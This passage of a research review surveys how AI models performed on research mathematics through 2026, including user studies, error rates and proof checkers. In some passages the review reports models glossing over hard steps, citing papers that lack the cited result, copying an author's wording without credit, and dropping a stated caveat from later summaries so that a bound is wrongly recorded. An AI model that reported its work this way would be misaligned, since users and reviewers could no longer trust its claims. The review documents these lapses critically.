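OpenAI's release of hundreds of proofs on October 6, 2026 is further evidence. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count full or partial results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, and 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking language that would reject an algebraic slip of the kind Hart found.

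The models have also become much better at building examples. In 2023, Gowers watched GPT-4 fail to find seven suitable primes. In August 2026, his *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discussed ten results that OpenAI had just announced and called them extraordinarily impressive. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Gowers ranks finding such a group among the most important problems in group theory.

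Gowers still doubted that the models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have led to many more results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and OpenAI's release two months later weakened that argument. But the models still fail on most hard open problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, taking into account their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

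Memorization is harder to classify, because models still rely on earlier work but can now adapt it. For one problem in the June test, Richard Schwartz took a theorem he had published about paper Möbius bands and changed the setting so that his earlier results would not apply directly. Three systems solved the problem by translating his published proof into the new setting. In 2023, Gowers had found GPT-4 incapable of adapting a ready-made example in this way. Several of the solutions copied Schwartz's wording and labels without citing him, which Abouzaid and colleagues say referees would have treated as plagiarism in a human author. On another problem, a system found a correct proof by a new route that impressed the referees.

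Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, considers the models' absorption of all past work in mathematics, which no human can match, a key reason for their success. If so, asking whether a model memorizes or reasons is less useful than it seemed in 2023, because a mathematician who recognizes that an old proof fits a new problem also uses both memory and reasoning.

### Errors that researchers still report

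Models still write proofs that sound right but have a gap. GPT-4 would verify trivial facts at length, such as that each corner of a cube has three neighbors, and then assert what it could not prove. In June 2026 the referees described something similar in much more advanced mathematics. The systems explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. By October the citations had improved, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

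Such errors can survive several rounds of checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own reviewers had missed these mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 of the proofs it released on October 6. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for mathematics at this level, and human authors publish errors too. Finding a mistake may now take a specialist or a dedicated checker, whereas in 2023 Hart needed only school algebra.

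Users therefore still have to check the models' output. Idrissi, a mathematician who uses the models heavily in research, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they need considerable supervision. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He values their objections but does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

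Models could make this easier by indicating when they are unsure, which Collins and colleagues had asked developers to work on. First Proof used negative scores to encourage this, but GPT-6 Astra still submitted solutions to all ten problems, and three fell short. Siege submitted solutions to only five, and two were incorrect.

These tests don't measure whether a current model would still withdraw a correct answer when someone asks "are you sure?", because nobody replied to the systems during the tests. A high score for proofs doesn't settle the question, since GPT-4 could square √2 − 2 but still backed down when questioned. To measure this, researchers would have to challenge a model's correct answers and count how often it withdraws them. They would also have to challenge its wrong answers, because otherwise a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score.

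## How was the study received, and what have later studies with human users found?

Collins and colleagues turned their results into advice for developers, mathematicians and people who evaluate models. They want developers to build models that indicate how uncertain their answers are, and that act on a user's correction instead of apologizing and repeating the error. They also want models to explain their steps when asked and keep answers short. They acknowledge that it is difficult to get accurate estimates of uncertainty from a language model, and that an explanation can be misleading. They also doubt that brevity suits every field, since patients may prefer a longer, more sympathetic reply from a medical chatbot.

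"Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions" advises mathematicians to pay attention, because fluent prose makes errors easy to miss and people tend to trust an answer just because a machine produced it. It says mathematicians can use models for definitions and proof outlines, but shouldn't assume that a model that does well at one task will do well at another. Its warning against relying on models for heavy algebra is now the most outdated part of its advice. It also recommends that evaluators include users and subject experts in their tests, and ask whether people need the assistance at all.

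These recommendations are sensible responses to what participants did and complained about, but the experiment did not test how much each would help. For example, the team never compared a model that states its uncertainty with one that doesn't.

### The public account

The university's June 2024 release, by Sarah Collins, makes the findings sound firmer than the paper does. It describes the participants as 25 mathematicians, but the 25 entries may come from fewer people, and not all of them had studied for a mathematics degree.

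The release also states that less confident participants were "more likely" to rate wrong responses as correct. This may well be true, but the paper reports only instances, not rates. In their September 2023 talk, Collins and colleagues referred only to "25 entries" and "instances", so the stronger wording came later. AIhub, a website about AI research, republished Collins's text with both claims in July 2024.

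According to the release, participants' differing experience with prompts often affected the quality of the responses they got. The paper doesn't establish this either.

### Citations, reuse and follow-up work

Other researchers have cited the study, but none appear to have published work that uses CheckMate or reanalyzes MathConverse. Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism either, and the fullest account of the study's weaknesses is the authors' own.

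*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) states that no open dataset captures real people engaged in complex reasoning, so it uses simulated users who point out errors in 10,000 faulty solutions. This overlooks MathConverse, which contains such conversations, though its 261 exchanges would be far too few to train a model. The simulated users always identify the first wrong step, whereas the Cambridge participants asked what a symbol meant, raised vague doubts or accepted the error.

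The argument for interactive evaluation has spread more widely than the tools. MathArena, a platform that compares models on mathematics, tests them without users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper about the platform, lists interactive problem-solving first among the capabilities that MathArena does not test. Some benchmarks include several rounds of dialogue, but a model may write the user's part. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, describes one in which GPT-4o generated the follow-up questions.

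Several of the Cambridge researchers went on to make broader proposals. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI "thought partners", which would reason about what the user knows and wants as well as about the problem. Mina Lee, who led the Stanford study that CheckMate drew on, is a co-author. The article sets out goals for designers rather than repeating the CheckMate experiment on a larger scale. Katherine Collins and Adrian Weller then examined the dangers of such systems in *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (2025).

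### Do scores without users predict results with them?

Two larger studies by other teams made the comparison missing from the Cambridge experiment. Both found that a model's score on its own was a poor predictor of how well people did with its help.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used static benchmark. In the main study, 650 paid online workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to one of two models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They could ask the model anything, and each correct answer earned them a small bonus. The main study and its pilots produced 7,336 conversations.

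The team also put every question to each model 50 times without a user. When the model could answer only with a letter, which is the more common format, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. When it could answer in its own words, the difference was still 10 points. Across questions, accuracy with and without users had a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if adding a user had made no difference.

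On average, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when users worked with them. The benchmark therefore gave the right ranking but overstated the practical difference between the models.

Only 34% of the conversations matched the assumption behind benchmarks, that a person enters the question more or less word for word and then submits the model's answer. Many people asked a related question or left out information. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that a user got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so the main problem was not that people ignored correct answers.

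On balance the models helped. People who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to a model, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The Cambridge study could not measure how often a conversation misleads people, but the 10% figure gives a rough estimate.

The medical results were worse. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten invented cases. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

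| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing a course of action.

The gap in the first row may be partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The second row is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single choice, and the gap there is about 12 points.

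Information got lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message omitted important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer.

Exam questions and simulated patients were poor substitutes for real users. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. The team then had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they found different cases easy.

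Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on their own conversations. On questions it had not seen, the simulator's accuracy with GPT-4o correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63, up from 0.41 before training. With Llama the correlation was 0.65, but Llama's accuracy without any user already correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.61.

Neither study involved proofs, and both used models from 2024. A mathematician is also more likely to state a problem completely than a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. The results therefore apply more directly to students, who may not know what to ask, than to researchers.

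### Mathematicians at work

Collins and colleagues expected people to use the models differently as the models improved. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), two early-career mathematicians still described AI as useless for their work. That view would have been unusual by autumn 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). When asked which tasks they use AI for, 227 answered, and most of the other 41 use it very little.

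One respondent reported using AI to prove technical lemmas more often than they would like, but refusing to ask it for whole solutions. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was informal and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Still, the responses suggest a limit to the CheckMate ratings, since a participant can rate a response "definitely helpful" and yet regret not having found the step alone.

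Papers also suggest that use is growing. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines the AI use that mathematicians disclose in their manuscripts, so it misses any use they don't disclose. They most often report help with language and formatting, but a substantial fraction report help with proofs, formalization or choosing problems.

In *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026), Li, Saha and colleagues give a much closer view of how mathematicians steer an AI system. From June 16 to July 24, 2026, they directed one at a problem open since 1953. The problem involves a table of numbers *a*ᵢⱼ. Each row gets a sign *x*ᵢ and each column a sign *y*ⱼ, equal to 1 or −1, chosen to make the sum of all the products *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ as large as possible. This maximum is hard to compute. Replacing the signs with unit vectors makes the computation easy, but the resulting maximum may be too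 large. Grothendieck's constant, *K*, is the smallest number such that the easy maximum is never more than *K* times the true one.

Mathematicians find upper bounds on *K* through schemes for turning the vectors back into signs. A scheme of quality γ shows that *K* is at most π/(2γ). The AI system tried six ways of finding a better scheme, which all failed for the same reason. When it began a seventh, the mathematicians told it to prove that no scheme could do much better. An earlier theorem implies that the best schemes give bounds arbitrarily close to *K*, so an upper limit on γ gives a lower bound on *K*. After the mathematicians intervened twice more, the system proved that γ is at most 11/12. This makes *K* at least π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11, or about 1.714, up from the previous lower bound of about 1.677.

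Li and colleagues gave about 40 instructions over roughly 240 sessions. They found the system very good at carrying out a plan but unreliable at choosing one or keeping track of its own results. For instance, it built a fast program with a warning that its scores were safe only for exploration. The warning was missing from later summaries, and the system recorded a new upper bound that it eventually had to withdraw.

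Their explanation is that models learn from published papers, which leave out the failed attempts and changes of direction. They recommend training and evaluating models on records of the process of doing mathematics. The explanation is plausible, but they had no unsteered run for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 40 instructions were necessary. Stronger models have also come out since.

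*CrowdMath* (2026) had already introduced a test like this, built from online discussions in which people worked on open problems together. Six leading models could often predict how a discussion would continue, but they frequently confused finished proofs with partial progress. Such a test is cheaper than a user study because the same discussions can be reused for every new model, but it does not show how a model would respond to a person who objects to its proof.

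Some developers are now building tools around the habits the Cambridge team asked for. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workspace in which several AI agents work on a problem while the mathematician redirects them. Margin notes mark the parts of a proof that the agents' reviews could not settle, and the system keeps a record of failed attempts. Early users solved open problems with it, but these individual successes don't show which features helped.

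### Catching a convincing but wrong proof

Jiang, one of the study's two lead authors, said in the release that it is easy to be fooled by the models' responses. Mathematicians still worry about this. Lauren Williams of Harvard told Nature that AI can produce convincing-looking work with mistakes that take a long time to find. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) offers a reason. Weak human proofs tend to have a "smell", superficial faults that make an expert suspicious before checking any step. A model that writes polished prose even when the argument fails would remove this warning.

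How often readers miss such errors is still largely unknown. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in well-written proofs and counting how many of them readers find without help, but the available studies do something easier. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 possible errors that an AI checker had flagged in AI-written proofs, so they knew where to look. They confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms, because the checker had expected the proofs to cover a case that the statement did not require.

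In the same study, a model received a summary of each of the 26 errors and wrote a new proof each time. All 26 new proofs avoided the error described. GPT-4 often failed to make such corrections in 2023. But the summaries were accurate and specific, and many users can only say that something looks wrong.

For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded models' proofs of research-level problems. Logical errors were the most common fault and appeared in 40% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6. As in the Cambridge ratings, a flawed proof can still be useful. GPT-5.4 made a contribution that could help an expert in about 60% of its attempts.

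### Could proof checkers replace user studies?

If a computer can check a proof, it matters much less whether the user can. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares an AI that writes 100 unchecked papers a day with one that writes ten a year, each with a formally verified proof. It argues that the second is better because other mathematicians could build on its results without fear of hidden errors. AI systems also now solve research problems without human help once started, as in First Proof. A test of how such a system converses with a user seems irrelevant.

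This argument is convincing about correctness. A proof checker is far more reliable than a participant who is unsure of the mathematics, tired or lazy. But it only establishes that the formal statement follows, and someone still has to check that this statement means what the paper claims. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* makes this point about OpenAI's results, and adds that human reviewers' judgments need checking too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against comparing systems by a single headline result, because results depend on different mixtures of machine checking and human judgment.

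The Cambridge participants often wanted definitions, the reason behind a step or, in one case, the intuition behind a proof, rather than a finished proof. A proof checker can't check whether a student understood the answer. It also wouldn't have signalled to Li and colleagues' system that it should stop looking for better schemes, because it accepts any correct proof, even of an unimportant result.
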